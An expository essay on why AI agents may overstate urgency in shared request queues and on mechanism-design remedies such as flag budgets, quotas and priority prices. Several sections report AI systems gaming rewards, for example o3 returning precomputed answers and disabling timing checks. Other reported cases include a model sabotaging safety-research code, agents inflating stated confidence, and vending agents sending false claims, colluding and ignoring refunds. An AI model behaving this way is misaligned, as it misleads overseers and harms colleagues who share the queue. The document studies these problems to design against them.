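The models in the bug-report and triage studies gained nothing by rating a case too high. An agent with its own request in the queue may gain, and training can teach it to exaggerate even if nobody intends that. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a measured objective as written but in a way its designer did not intend. When the objective is the reward used to train a model, they also call it reward hacking.

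An early case involved CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) described an agent that learned to play for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

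Language models have found similar shortcuts in programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its code returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and disabled a step that the scoring program needed to measure the time. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. The model could see the scoring code in most of the research tasks, which may explain the difference.

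Reward hacking can also affect behavior outside the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned tricks such as ending the test program early with a signal that every test had passed. It then misbehaved elsewhere, and in 12% of attempts it sabotaged code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the cheating continued. An agent that learns to set false priority levels might therefore become less honest in other ways, but the researchers did not test this.

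A priority field would be easier to exploit than a scoring program, because setting the field is part of the agent's job and the agent would not have to tamper with anything. The exaggeration would also be harder to prove. A program that returns a copied answer is plainly cheating, but an agent that marks a P3 request as P1 can usually describe how a delay might do harm.

Even so, an agent will learn to overstate urgency only if its reward depends on how soon other people respond and urgent flags make them respond sooner. An agent trained alone on coding problems would not learn this, because its reward doesn't depend on anyone else's response.

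### How a reward could favor false flags

In this invented example, an agent's reward for each request is 1 minus 0.1 for every hour the request waits. While few senders use the flag, a flagged request waits 1 hour and an unflagged one waits 6. Once everyone flags everything, a flagged request waits 6 hours, and if one agent stops flagging, its requests go to the back of the queue and wait 11.

| What other senders do | Reward if the agent flags | Reward if it does not |
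|---|---|---|
| Few of them flag | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All of them flag | 0.4 | −0.1 |

During training, the agent will sometimes flag a routine request by chance. Those requests earn 0.5 more reward than the others, so training makes flagging more likely, even if the agent does not understand queues.

Once everyone flags, the flag no longer speeds anything up, and the agent's reward is back at 0.4, where it would have been if nobody had exaggerated. Stopping would lower the agent's reward by 0.5, so further training on the same reward will not undo the habit. Urgent requests now wait 6 hours instead of 1.

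The reward leaves out the delay to everyone else. If the team's capacity is fixed, a false flag that saves one request five hours adds five hours in total to the others. A reward that weighted everyone's waiting time equally would add 0.5 for the hours saved and subtract 0.5 for the hours added, so flagging a routine request would gain nothing. Flagging an urgent request would still increase the reward if its waiting time were weighted more heavily.

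A developer could easily miss the problem if they trained one agent among simulated colleagues who always answer a flag within an hour. The agent would earn 0.9 for every flagged request throughout training. The crowded queue would appear only when many copies of the agent started work at the same company.

Agents can also respond to such a score without being trained on it. The email-sorting agent described earlier did so when its instructions explained its score. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could record that "urgent" messages get faster answers.

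Users could have the same effect by choosing whichever assistants get results. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this kind of selection. They prompted three models to write both selfish and cooperative strategies for games in which players can support the group or take advantage of it. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user tended to copy the model and attitude (selfish or cooperative) of users whose assistants had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players' combined payoffs were low.

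The payoffs in one of the games show why group size matters. A player who contributes gives up 1 point, and the whole group shares 2 points equally, so the contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Similarly, the more senders share a queue, the less of the delay from a false flag falls on the sender who raised it. But the simulated users cared only about payoffs. A real employee might stop using an assistant that annoyed colleagues, even if it got quick answers.

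### Stated confidence and scarce places

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a priority flag in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. In their main experiment, six agents each offered material for a web search query and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. The system would use the material from the two most confident agents. The agents were two copies each of three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two small Qwen3 models.

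The researchers saved each agent's material, evidence and first statement of confidence. They then asked the same model to state its confidence again under one of three conditions. The neutral condition attached no payoff to the answer. In the second, the agent gained if the system selected it. The third added a score for accuracy. Each condition covered 200 queries and produced 1,200 reports.

| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in confidence from neutral | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off |
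|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.218 is more than a fifth of the scale. "Eligible" agents are those whose first stated confidence was too low to win a place. The neutral condition was necessary because models do not repeat their answers exactly. Even with no payoff, the second answer differed from the first by 0.185 on average, though no eligible agent crossed the cut-off.

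The agents' evidence had not changed, so they probably raised their confidence because of the payoff. This is the test suggested earlier for telling mistakes from exaggeration for advantage. The system could choose only two of the six agents, however confident they all claimed to be, so most of them could not have benefited.

The accuracy score reduced exaggeration more than expected from the payoffs alone. An agent's expected penalty was the square of the amount by which it overstated its confidence. An agent that believed its material had a 40% chance of being relevant but claimed 60% lost 0.04 on average, while a place was worth 1. The expected gain from exaggerating was still large, yet nearly half of the eligible agents stayed below the cut-off.

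Some of that apparent restraint may have been a failure to work out what paid. In a separate test with the same kind of accuracy score, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. The tool did not point out the best one. In that test, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. The comparison is loose because the two tests differed in other ways, but it suggests that models may exaggerate more when the advantage is easy to see. (The paper also proposes a scoring mechanism to remove the advantage.)

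In another part of the study, which resembles escalation at work, six specialist agents investigated a database fault, and the system passed on the findings of the two most confident. A program chose each agent's report by calculating which one would earn the most. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, the two chosen agents met the benchmark's standard for success in 50% of cases, compared with about 91% when the payoffs made honest reports the best choice. These figures show how much harm agents could do if they fully exploited the rule, but not what language models do without such a program.

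The main experiment measured confidence under stated payoffs, not urgency at work. An agent in a company usually receives a task with no mention of points for being chosen. The models may have treated the payoff as part of a game, and they might behave differently if exaggerating delayed a real colleague.

Researchers could adapt the design to priority flags. They could save a set of support tickets and the priority each agent first gave its own ticket, then ask each agent to set the priority again. They would tell some agents that their score depended only on their own ticket's waiting time, tell others that it depended on the whole team's, and tell a neutral group nothing about a score. If the agents raised their priorities only when their own waiting time counted, that would be direct evidence that they exaggerate for advantage.

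### Emails between competing sellers

Agents also make false or manipulative statements without being told that a particular statement will earn points. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails from a competitive version of the vending-machine simulation described earlier. Typically, four agents ran rival machines at one location for a simulated year, each scored on its own profit. They could email one another and trade money or goods. Their instructions told them to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception.

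A language model classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Each of the 20 simulations had at least one such email. Two models from other companies flagged similar shares, 11.5% and 10.4%, but only 7.4% of the emails were flagged by all three.

Few of these emails are likely to have used false urgency. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion, such as a proposal to fix prices. Manipulation and threats together made up the remaining 14% or so, which is about 1.8% of all emails. "Artificial urgency" is one of several examples in the definition of manipulation, alongside guilt-tripping and presenting unfair terms as generous.

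The true share of emails with false urgency could be higher or lower than 1.8%. Each email received one main label, and collusion took precedence over manipulation, so an email that proposed fixed prices and also invented a deadline would count as collusion. An agent that flags its own request as a priority is asking for help, but the urgency in these emails could serve a different purpose. In an example from the study's labeling guide, a seller notices that a rival's machine is empty and presses for a quick sale, offering drinks at three times their cost and insisting that this is the rival's only way to restock in time.

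Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Most concerned past payments or deliveries, such as whether the sender had already paid. The agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records, and in 73% of those cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues also examined summaries of the agents' reasoning, which were available for 131 false-claim emails. None of these showed a plan to deceive. Of the 87 summaries for other kinds of misaligned email, 33 showed deliberate intent, most often to collude. Such summaries can omit intentions, so these counts are minimums.

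Agents may have been more likely to send misaligned emails when they were short of stock. When a sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for its simulation, the odds that its email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high. That would raise a 12% chance of misalignment to about 18%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if agents were less truthful when they needed help. But the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the other two judges, and neither result was statistically significant. It was 1.10 when the researchers counted only emails that all three judges had classed as misaligned.

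An exploratory analysis found a much stronger link between low stock and manipulation alone, with a ratio of 8.61 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 39). The estimate is very imprecise because there were few such emails. The study does not separate agents that exaggerated to obtain stock from those that had other reasons.

Agents were also more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one from the same counterpart. The odds were 1.65 times as high, and the link remained when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behavior. If priority flags worked the same way, one agent's exaggeration could lead others to exaggerate before any of them had learned that it benefited them. The study is observational, so it cannot establish that the earlier email caused the later one.

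Agents that were better at running a business were not more honest, since a model's profit when it ran a machine alone had almost no correlation with its share of misaligned emails. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, earned a record average balance in the competitive simulation while inventing rival quotes to get better terms from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. This resembles the reward in the queue example, which did not count harm to other people.

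These agents had not been trained in the simulation, so the results do not show what further training for profit would do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to compete for an audience's approval made their output more successful but also more deceptive.

### Evidence of restraint

Language models do not always misreport when they have the opportunity. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to represent applicants for jobs, high schools and nursery places. Five applicants each submitted a ranking of five places, and a fixed procedure matched applicants to places. The agents knew everyone's true preferences, which made it easier to find a lie that would get them a better place.

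Under a procedure called deferred acceptance, applicants can never gain by misreporting their preferences. Each applicant applies to its first choice, each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and rejected applicants move on to their next choice. In an earlier experiment with people, only 45% to 55% reported truthfully under this procedure, compared with 65% to 70% under a modified version in which applicants can sometimes gain by lying. The models reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than people under both procedures.

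However, false reports alone do not prove self-interest, because the models sometimes misreported even when honesty was best. Under another procedure, top trading cycles, lying never helps, and honest reports always produce an efficient result, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some versions of the job market, fewer than half of the results were efficient, so at least one agent must have misreported in most of those trials, although it had nothing to gain.

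The comparison with priority flags is limited because an applicant that misreports its preferences may end up with a place it likes less, whereas an agent may be able to flag its requests as urgent at no risk to itself. The models' honesty in matching is encouraging for a queue whose rules make honesty the best choice, but it is weaker evidence of how they would behave in one that rewards exaggeration.

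Agents also help one another without being told to. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward did favors for other agents in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark, sometimes because the other agent had asked. This counts against the idea that agents care only about their own scores. But a helpful agent might also inflate priority signals by adding its own "urgent" label to a colleague's request.

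A group of agents can leave capacity unused, which may look like restraint. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents submit jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. Each agent was instructed to complete its own job. The larger server had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. In a controlled test of 1,152 decisions, two of the models never tried the larger server unless the instructions explained that it might recover.

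When the researchers shared a record of one successful job on the recovered server, the agents crowded onto that server. In one setup, nine jobs remained, and one server could complete six jobs while the other could complete two. All nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server, so six jobs succeeded, three failed, and the smaller server went unused. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success, but any one of them could have guaranteed its own success by choosing the smaller server.

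The agents were therefore not holding back for the sake of others, and they also missed an easy advantage for themselves. They had the same information and made the same choice. With two other models, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent in a group a different number without telling it how to use the number. The agents then spread their requests across the servers and completed more jobs. Agents built on one model might likewise all mark their requests urgent after reading the same news of a staff shortage, even without a reward for doing so.

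Other groups of agents have asked for too much. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, though other differences between the runs may have contributed to the gap. If each agent had requested at random, at a rate that matched the capacity, the system would have been overloaded about 26% to 31% of the time in the two configurations for which the paper gives figures.

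Agents that requested the resource lost a point whenever demand exceeded capacity, and those that stayed out gained one. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents reasoning alike from the same recent history. Most of the models were old, and many had prompts that gave them a personality such as "optimist" or "contrarian", so current agents may behave differently.

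## Signal budgets

A signal budget gives each sender a fixed number of priority signals for a period, such as two flags a month. If an agent uses a flag on a routine request, it has one fewer for urgent requests later in the period. It therefore has to decide which of its requests are most urgent, which it wouldn't have to do if it could mark them all urgent without penalty.

In the earlier example, prompt handling was worth 10 points for an urgent request and 1 point for a routine one. Suppose a sender has two flags, two urgent requests and 18 routine ones. If it flags honestly, it gets 20 points from the flagged requests, and if it moves one flag to a routine request, it gets 11. With no limit on flags, it would have flagged all 20 requests.

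The sender has a reason to be honest here only because it gains more from prompt handling of urgent requests than of other requests. In the reward example of the previous section, a flag was worth the same to the agent on every request. A budget would make that agent send fewer flags, but would give it no reason to reserve them for urgent requests.

### Linked decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved a general version of this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. In their first example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. Ideally, the stronger preference would win a disagreement. With a single decision, however, everyone would claim a strength of 2, so the pair can do no better than vote and toss a coin to break ties. With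 two decisions, each person can instead say which one they care about more.

With many decisions, the rule gives each person a budget of claims. Each person must claim each of the four preferences on exactly a quarter of the decisions, and the rule then treats the claims as true. Someone who cares strongly about one decision and weakly about another could swap the two claims, but would then be more likely to win the decision they care less about.

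The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The decisions are separate copies of the same problem, and preferences are independent across decisions and between people.
- Each person's payoff depends only on that person's own preferences and adds up across decisions.
- The designer knows how often each preference occurs.
- The rule that the designer wants to carry out is efficient, so no other rule could raise one person's average payoff without lowering someone else's.

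Under these conditions, as K grows, each person's payoff in every equilibrium approaches the average payoff under full honesty, without any payments. A person who is as truthful as the budget permits also gets close to that payoff whatever the others do. With three or more participants, the rule must also guard against collusion. It checks whether a group's claims vary suspiciously with another person's claims and, if so, replaces the group's claims with random ones.

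Some lies remain because people rarely have exactly the expected mix of preferences, and someone with unusually many strong ones must understate a few. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of forced lies across K decisions on the order of 1/√K, so 100 times as many decisions cut it to about a tenth. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosened one bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds and the share of lies still approaches zero as decisions are added. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* gives a refined scheme whose losses shrink much faster.

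Requests for help fit some of these assumptions badly. An outage makes many requests urgent at once, so their urgency is not independent, and few organizations know how often each sender's requests are urgent. Requests also arrive one after another. Jackson and Sonnenschein cover that case with a version in which nobody can repeat a claim after using up its allowance, but participants must be patient enough to value later decisions almost as much as current ones. An agent scored only on its current ticket lacks that patience and would use a flag at once, because next week's tickets do not affect its score.

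### How many flags to allow

Suppose a sender makes 20 requests a month, and each has a 10% chance of being urgent, independently of the others. It has two flags a month, which matches its average number of urgent requests. It still has more urgent requests than flags in about 32% of months, and about 26% of its urgent requests overall go unflagged. In another 39% of months, it has at least one flag to spare.

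A larger allowance covers more of the urgent requests but leaves more spare flags, which a self-interested sender will spend on routine requests.

| Flags a month | Months with too few flags | Urgent requests left unflagged | Precision if the sender spends every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 56% | 88% |
| 2 | 32% | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 13% | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 3% | 49% |

Setting the flag budget over more requests reduces both problems. With 200 requests and 20 flags, the unflagged share falls to roughly 8%, about a third of the earlier figure and close to what the 1/√K rule predicts for ten times as many requests.

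The right total also depends on the receivers' capacity. In the earlier example, the team can promptly handle 20 of its 100 daily requests. Suppose those requests come from 20 senders, five each, and each request has a 5% chance of being urgent. Each sender gets one flag a day and uses it on an urgent request if it has one, or on a routine request if it doesn't. Only about 23% of flags then mark urgent requests, but the team can handle all 20 flagged requests, so about 90% of urgent requests get prompt attention, compared with 20% when everyone flags everything.

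### A currency for email

Byron Reeves, a communication professor at Stanford, co-founded a company that sold a signal budget for office email. According to Stanford Magazine's *Virtual Lessons, Real Productivity* (2012), the product was an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that gave every employee a weekly allotment of a made-up currency called Serios. Senders attached Serios to messages to show their importance, and recipients could sort their inboxes by the amount. Reeves considered Outlook's existing red exclamation mark for urgent mail meaningless because people could use it without limit. According to Growth Business, employees could also save or trade their Serios, and recipients could send back more than they had received, the same amount or none.

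Reeves and colleagues tested the currency in a large company (*A Marketplace for Attention*, 2008). According to the abstract, reproduced in Ascher (2008), workers attached different amounts to different messages, and the amount made a statistically significant difference to how quickly recipients opened them. The company's own research found that people read messages carrying 25 or more Serios nearly twice as quickly as messages carrying none.

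Recipients evidently took the currency into account. By contrast, *Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) reported laboratory experiments in which charging postage for email made senders more selective, but recipients did not read the payment as a sign of importance. However, faster opening does not show that the messages with more Serios deserved it, and Reeves had a commercial interest in the result.

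Davis (2008), summarizing the study, notes that people were surprisingly slow to open messages with only a few Serios attached. The researchers' explanation was that a small amount marked a message as unimportant, while a message with none might still be important. A sender with a mildly important message may therefore do better to attach none, which would leave the middle of the scale unused.

### Signals in job and residency applications

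In the late 2000s, candidates for economics jobs applied to an average of 80 employers each, so employers could learn little about a candidate's interest from an application. In 2006, the American Economic Association began letting each candidate send a signal of special interest to at most two employers. Coles, Cawley and colleagues (2010), in *The Job Market for New Economists*, asked candidates where they would have sent a third signal, and surveyed some who had sent none. This let them compare employers that received a signal with employers a candidate liked about as much but had not signaled.

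Applications to economics departments led to interviews 24.7% of the time without a signal and 31.5% of the time with one. The difference was 20.9 percentage points at liberal arts colleges, which may worry that applicants really want a job at a research university. At other economics departments, it was 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

These figures do not prove that the signals caused the interviews, because candidates may have been a better fit for their first two choices than for their third. Coles et al. considered collecting three signals from each candidate and deleting one at random, but many colleagues thought this inappropriate in a real job market. An organization could more easily run a similar experiment on its own agents by removing a few flags at random from requests that can safely wait.

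Candidates also seemed reluctant to waste signals on the most selective employers, which were unlikely to take them into account. Senders of priority flags would have a similar reason to use them where they make a difference. If a team will respond immediately to a building-wide outage anyway, the sender gains nothing by flagging it and can save the flag for a less obvious problem. A receiver who works strictly by flags could then handle that problem before the outage.

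US medical residency programs, which train new doctors in a specialty, adopted the same idea. Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) gave applicants five signals in the 2020–21 season. In *The Otolaryngology Residency Program Preference Signaling Experience* (2022), Pletcher and colleagues reported that applicants received interview offers from 58% of the programs they signaled and 14% of those they did not. The rate was 23% for the program each applicant would have signaled next, which is a better comparison than the 14%.

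Orthopedic surgery applicants later received 30 signals each. That was enough to signal most of the programs they seriously hoped to enter, so programs began to treat a missing signal as a reason to reject an application, which made the signals work much like a limit on applications.

The number of signals each applicant can send matters. Suppose 1,000 applicants each send five signals, spread across 200 programs. A program receives 25 on average and could interview everyone who sent one. If applicants send 30 each, it receives 150 and must find another way to choose among them. The economists' data fit this pattern only loosely. A signal was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point higher chance of an interview at employers that received six or fewer signals, and a 3.9-point higher chance at those that received seven or more.

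### Caps on top ratings and grades

Armed forces have long limited how many officers can receive the best evaluation. In 1974 the US Air Force capped the top rating at 22% of officers. The cap was unpopular because it gave many good officers a lower mark than they were used to. The Air Force dropped it in 1978, and top ratings soon became the norm again. This suggests that a cap restrains inflation only while it lasts, because raters still want to help their own officers. Since 1997 the US Army has required senior raters to place fewer than half of the officers of each rank in the top category.

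A's rose from a third of all marks at Harvard in 2010 to more than 60% by 2025, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026). Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that the faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to limit A's to 20% of the undergraduates in a course plus four. That allows eight A's in a class of 20 and 20 in a class of 80 (GBH, 2026). The extra four protect small classes, where chance alone can produce an unusually large share of excellent students. The cap takes effect in fall 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

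A-minus grades have no limit, so some of the excess A grades will probably become A-minuses. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, describes the aim of giving at least an A-minus to everyone who does truly excellent work. If many professors do this, A-minus may become as common as A used to be. Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme avoids this shift because it budgets every level.

The faculty also approved a measure closer to a budget for the whole scale. *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, in Harvard Magazine, reports that they voted 498 to 157 to award internal honors by students' average percentile rank instead of grade-point average. Raising everyone's grade by the same amount doesn't change the ranks. A support team could likewise ask each sender to rank its open requests. No sender could then put all its requests first, though the team would still have to decide how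 to weigh one sender's first choice against another's.

### Priority quotas in computing

Data centers had the problem of inflated priority before AI agents did, because a program's owner can request high priority as easily as low. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma et al., 2015) describes Google's solution. Borg assigned programs to machines, and a high-priority program could push a lower-priority one off a machine. Teams therefore had to buy quota, which entitled them to a set amount of processing power, memory and disk space at a given priority for a period, typically months. Quota for higher priorities cost more, and Borg rejected programs that exceeded their team's quota.

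Google limited the quota it sold at production priority, the level for services that had to keep running, to what its machines could supply. Limiting flags to the number a team can handle follows the same principle. At the lowest priority, everyone had unlimited quota but no assurance that their programs would run.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that grew out of Google's experience with Borg, lets administrators set similar quotas. According to its documentation, if some users are not trusted, a malicious user could create programs at the highest possible priorities, causing other people's programs to be stopped or never start. An administrator can prevent this by limiting the resources each group of users may claim at each priority level.

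These quotas are easier to enforce than a budget for urgent messages. A program has to go through Borg or Kubernetes to run, but an agent that has used up its flags can still write "blocking the launch" in an ordinary message. A budget for flags therefore works best when receivers handle flagged requests first and learn to ignore urgent wording in unflagged messages.

### Spent, saved and traded flags

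A sender can run out of flags before an emergency. If the sender with 20 requests and two flags a month flags urgent requests as they arrive, there is about a 58% chance that both flags will be gone before an urgent request that comes last. The shortage is worse when urgent requests cluster. Suppose the sender has one urgent request in each of 11 months and 13 in the twelfth, when a system fails. The yearly average is still 10%, but the sender can flag only 13 of the 24 urgent requests, leaving 46% unflagged. A yearly allowance of 24 flags would cover them all, provided that the sender had not used any on non-urgent requests before the failure.

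Senders who fear running out of flags hoard them. A sender with one flag left may have a request for which prompt handling is worth 10 points, and a 10% chance that its next request will be worth 200. Saving the flag is worth at least 20 points on average, so the sender saves it, even though nine times out of ten the next request is less serious. This is sensible if the team is too busy to help with both, but if the team has time to spare, the first request waits unnecessarily. Many of Borg's users similarly bought more quota than they needed, as protection against future shortages, and Google responded by selling more lower-priority quota than its machines could supply.

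Flags that expire create the opposite problem, because they give senders a reason to use up any they don't need. With two flags a month each, 100 senders like the one above would have about 51 left over in total in an average month. If they used them all on routine requests in the last week, that week would have roughly as many false flags as urgent requests. Agents that share a model might well do this on the same day. Renewing different senders' allowances on different dates would spread out the false flags. Letting senders carry flags over would remove the reason to use them up, but many senders could then use large numbers of saved flags in the same week, so a limit on how many they can hold would still be necessary.

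Equal allowances work poorly when senders' needs differ. Suppose two departments each make 20 requests a month and can flag two, but 20% of one department's requests are urgent and only 2% of the other's. The first department will leave about 52% of its urgent requests unflagged. If both use all their flags, about 96% of the first department's flags will mark urgent requests, compared with only 20% of the second's. A receiver who treats both departments' flags alike will often help the wrong department.

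Harvard's arts courses have a dispute of this kind. *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that 91% of undergraduates in Theatre, Dance and Media courses received an A last year, compared with 63% across the college. The conductor of the Harvard Radcliffe Orchestra, which selects its members by a demanding audition, was uncomfortable ranking its players and suggested pass/fail marks for all performance courses. The newspaper's editorial board made a similar case for advanced mathematics and physics in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), arguing that students need exceptional preparation to enter those courses.

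However, the high share of A's does not show how much of the difference between departments is due to merit. One theater professor described grading in the department as "vibes-based". If Harvard had set each department's limit by its past grades, the most generous graders would have been allowed to give the most A's. A company that based each sender's flag allowance on past use would likewise reward exaggeration and give every sender a reason to use up its flags. The Harvard faculty rejected a proposal to let courses petition for an exemption, according to Global News.

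Trading can move flags to the senders that need them. If ten senders with two flags each could lend them freely, they would be in the same position as one sender with 200 requests and 20 flags, and the share of urgent requests left unflagged would fall from 26% to about 8%. But lenders will want something in return. A flag could then show only that its sender had more to offer, and senders with nothing urgent would have a reason to ask for the largest possible allowance.

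### Copies and sub-agents

Agents can often multiply their allowance more easily than people can, because many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are further copies of a model with their own instructions. If every agent receives two flags a month, an agent and its ten sub-agents have 22 flags between them, enough to flag all 20 of the agent's requests. Computer security researchers call the use of many identities to gain extra influence a Sybil attack. An agent can have this effect without bad intent, since it might start sub-agents simply to finish sooner. Banning an identity does not help much, as curl's maintainers found when people they had banned opened new accounts.

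The allowance therefore has to apply to the principal, so that flags from all of the principal's agents count against one total, just as Kubernetes can count all of a group's programs against one quota. Flags that an agent posts from an employee's account should count as the employee's own. A drawback is that an employee may arrive in the morning to find that an agent used the last flag overnight.

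The formula for the allowance can also reward splitting. Harvard allows 20 A's in one course of 80 students, but four courses of 20 could give 32 between them because each gets the extra four. Similarly, if a sender earns one flag for every ten requests, an agent can file ten trivial requests to earn another, which adds to the team's work as well as the number of flags. A fixed allowance for each principal avoids this.

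A shared allowance moves the competition for flags inside the principal's own group of agents. If each agent is scored only on its own task, the first to act will use up the flags, whether or not its task is the most urgent. The principal has a reason to prevent this because it bears the delay to all its requests. Agencies under the wartime Controlled Materials Plan similarly had to choose among their own projects. The principal could require its agents to submit proposed flags to a coordinator, either a person or another agent, that sees all the requests and is scored on them together. The channel also has to keep count of the remaining flags, because if ten agents each check a balance of one flag and then send a request at the same moment, all ten requests could go out flagged.

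Nobody appears to have published a trial of flag budgets for AI agents. Researchers could adapt the experiment by Zhou and colleagues on stated confidence by giving each agent several pieces of material and letting it claim high confidence for only one. If the agents usually chose their best piece, that would support giving them budgets. A second version could let agents start sub-agents with new budgets and record how many did so.

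### Emergency overrides

Under a strict budget, an agent that discovers a data breach after using all its flags would have to wait until next month to flag it. Most organizations will want an override for such cases. But an override is a priority signal above the flag, and if agents can use it at no loss to themselves, it can inflate like the "critical" level in the earlier model. Exceptions to the US rules for donor hearts likewise became more common after a reform meant to make them rarer.

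The size of the ordinary allowance determines how often honest senders need an override. With two flags a month, 100 senders like the one in the table would need about 51 overrides a month, too many to treat each as exceptional. With four flags, they would need about six. The larger allowance also makes misuse easier to notice, because an honest sender like these would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing an override in each of three successive months. But for a sender whose requests are urgent 20% of the time, that chance is about 5%, so a run of overrides could also mean that the sender's allowance is too small.

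An organization can deduct each override from the sender's flags for the next month. The sender can still report the breach at once, but it will have one less flag later. This restrains only a sender that cares about the next month, so it would not deter an agent whose task ends today unless the deduction affects its principal. Requiring a person to approve overrides would take up the attention that the budget was meant to protect, and it risks the approval fatigue described earlier. Auditing overrides afterward avoids the delay of waiting for approval.

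Many agents may use an override at the same time when a shared system fails. All of them may be right, but 50 alarms about one failure take time to read. The channel could group overrides that concern the same system and alert the team once, showing how many principals are affected. It should deduct little or nothing from each principal's budget for a confirmed emergency. Otherwise, agents may stay silent in the hope that someone else will use a flag to report it.

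## Costly signals and priority prices

With a priority price, senders pay for each flag but have no limit on how many they can use, unlike with a signal budget. This can make flags informative if the price is worth paying for an urgent request but too high for a routine one.

Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a signal can be believable when it is harder for some people to send than for others. In his model of the job market, employers can't observe ability, but education takes able workers less effort. If employers set the right standard, only able workers find it worth meeting, so a degree identifies them even if it taught them nothing. Alan Grafen reached a similar result for animals in 1990. An extravagant display can reliably show that a male is healthy if the same display would do more harm to a sickly male.

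A fee for a priority flag usually costs every sender the same, so it can sort requests only if some benefit more than others from prompt attention. In the team with 100 requests a day, where prompt handling is worth 10 points for an urgent request and 1 for a routine one, no sender would pay more than 1 point to flag a routine request. When only the five urgent requests carry flags, each flag gains its sender about 8.3 points, because an unflagged request would still have about a 17% chance of prompt handling. Any fee between 1 and about 8 points therefore makes honest flagging every sender's best choice. With a fee of half a point, senders would flag routine requests until about 40 requests had flags, and only half of the urgent ones would get prompt attention.

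A fee can't separate urgent requests from routine ones if the agent gains equally from flagging either. In the earlier reward example, a flag earned the agent 0.5 points for any request. The agent would flag everything at a fee below 0.5 and nothing at a fee above it, not even a data breach. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (Haviv and Winter, 2020) describes a scheme of random fees for customers who all mind waiting equally. Every customer buys priority, each at a different price. This maximizes the seller's revenue, but buying priority is then no sign of greater need.

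### Paying for other people's delay

One way to set the price is to charge each sender for the delay it imposes on others. Suppose a request takes 5 minutes to handle and its sender wants to go ahead of 12 people. Each of them waits 5 minutes longer, which adds up to an hour. If waiting costs each of them $30 an hour, the price is $30.

If the other 12 requests also take 5 minutes each, going first saves the sender an hour. A sender who loses $10 an hour by waiting would pay $30 to save $10, so has no reason to flag. A shop that loses $600 an hour because its checkout is down would gain $570 by flagging. The sender gains only if an hour's wait costs it more than it costs the people it passes, which is also when moving it ahead reduces the total cost of waiting.

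Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, worked out priority prices for a queue with one server and random arrivals. Users in the model differ in how much delay costs them, how long their jobs take and how much they want the service. With the right prices, users' own choices lead to the number of jobs and the order of service that give the whole system the most value.

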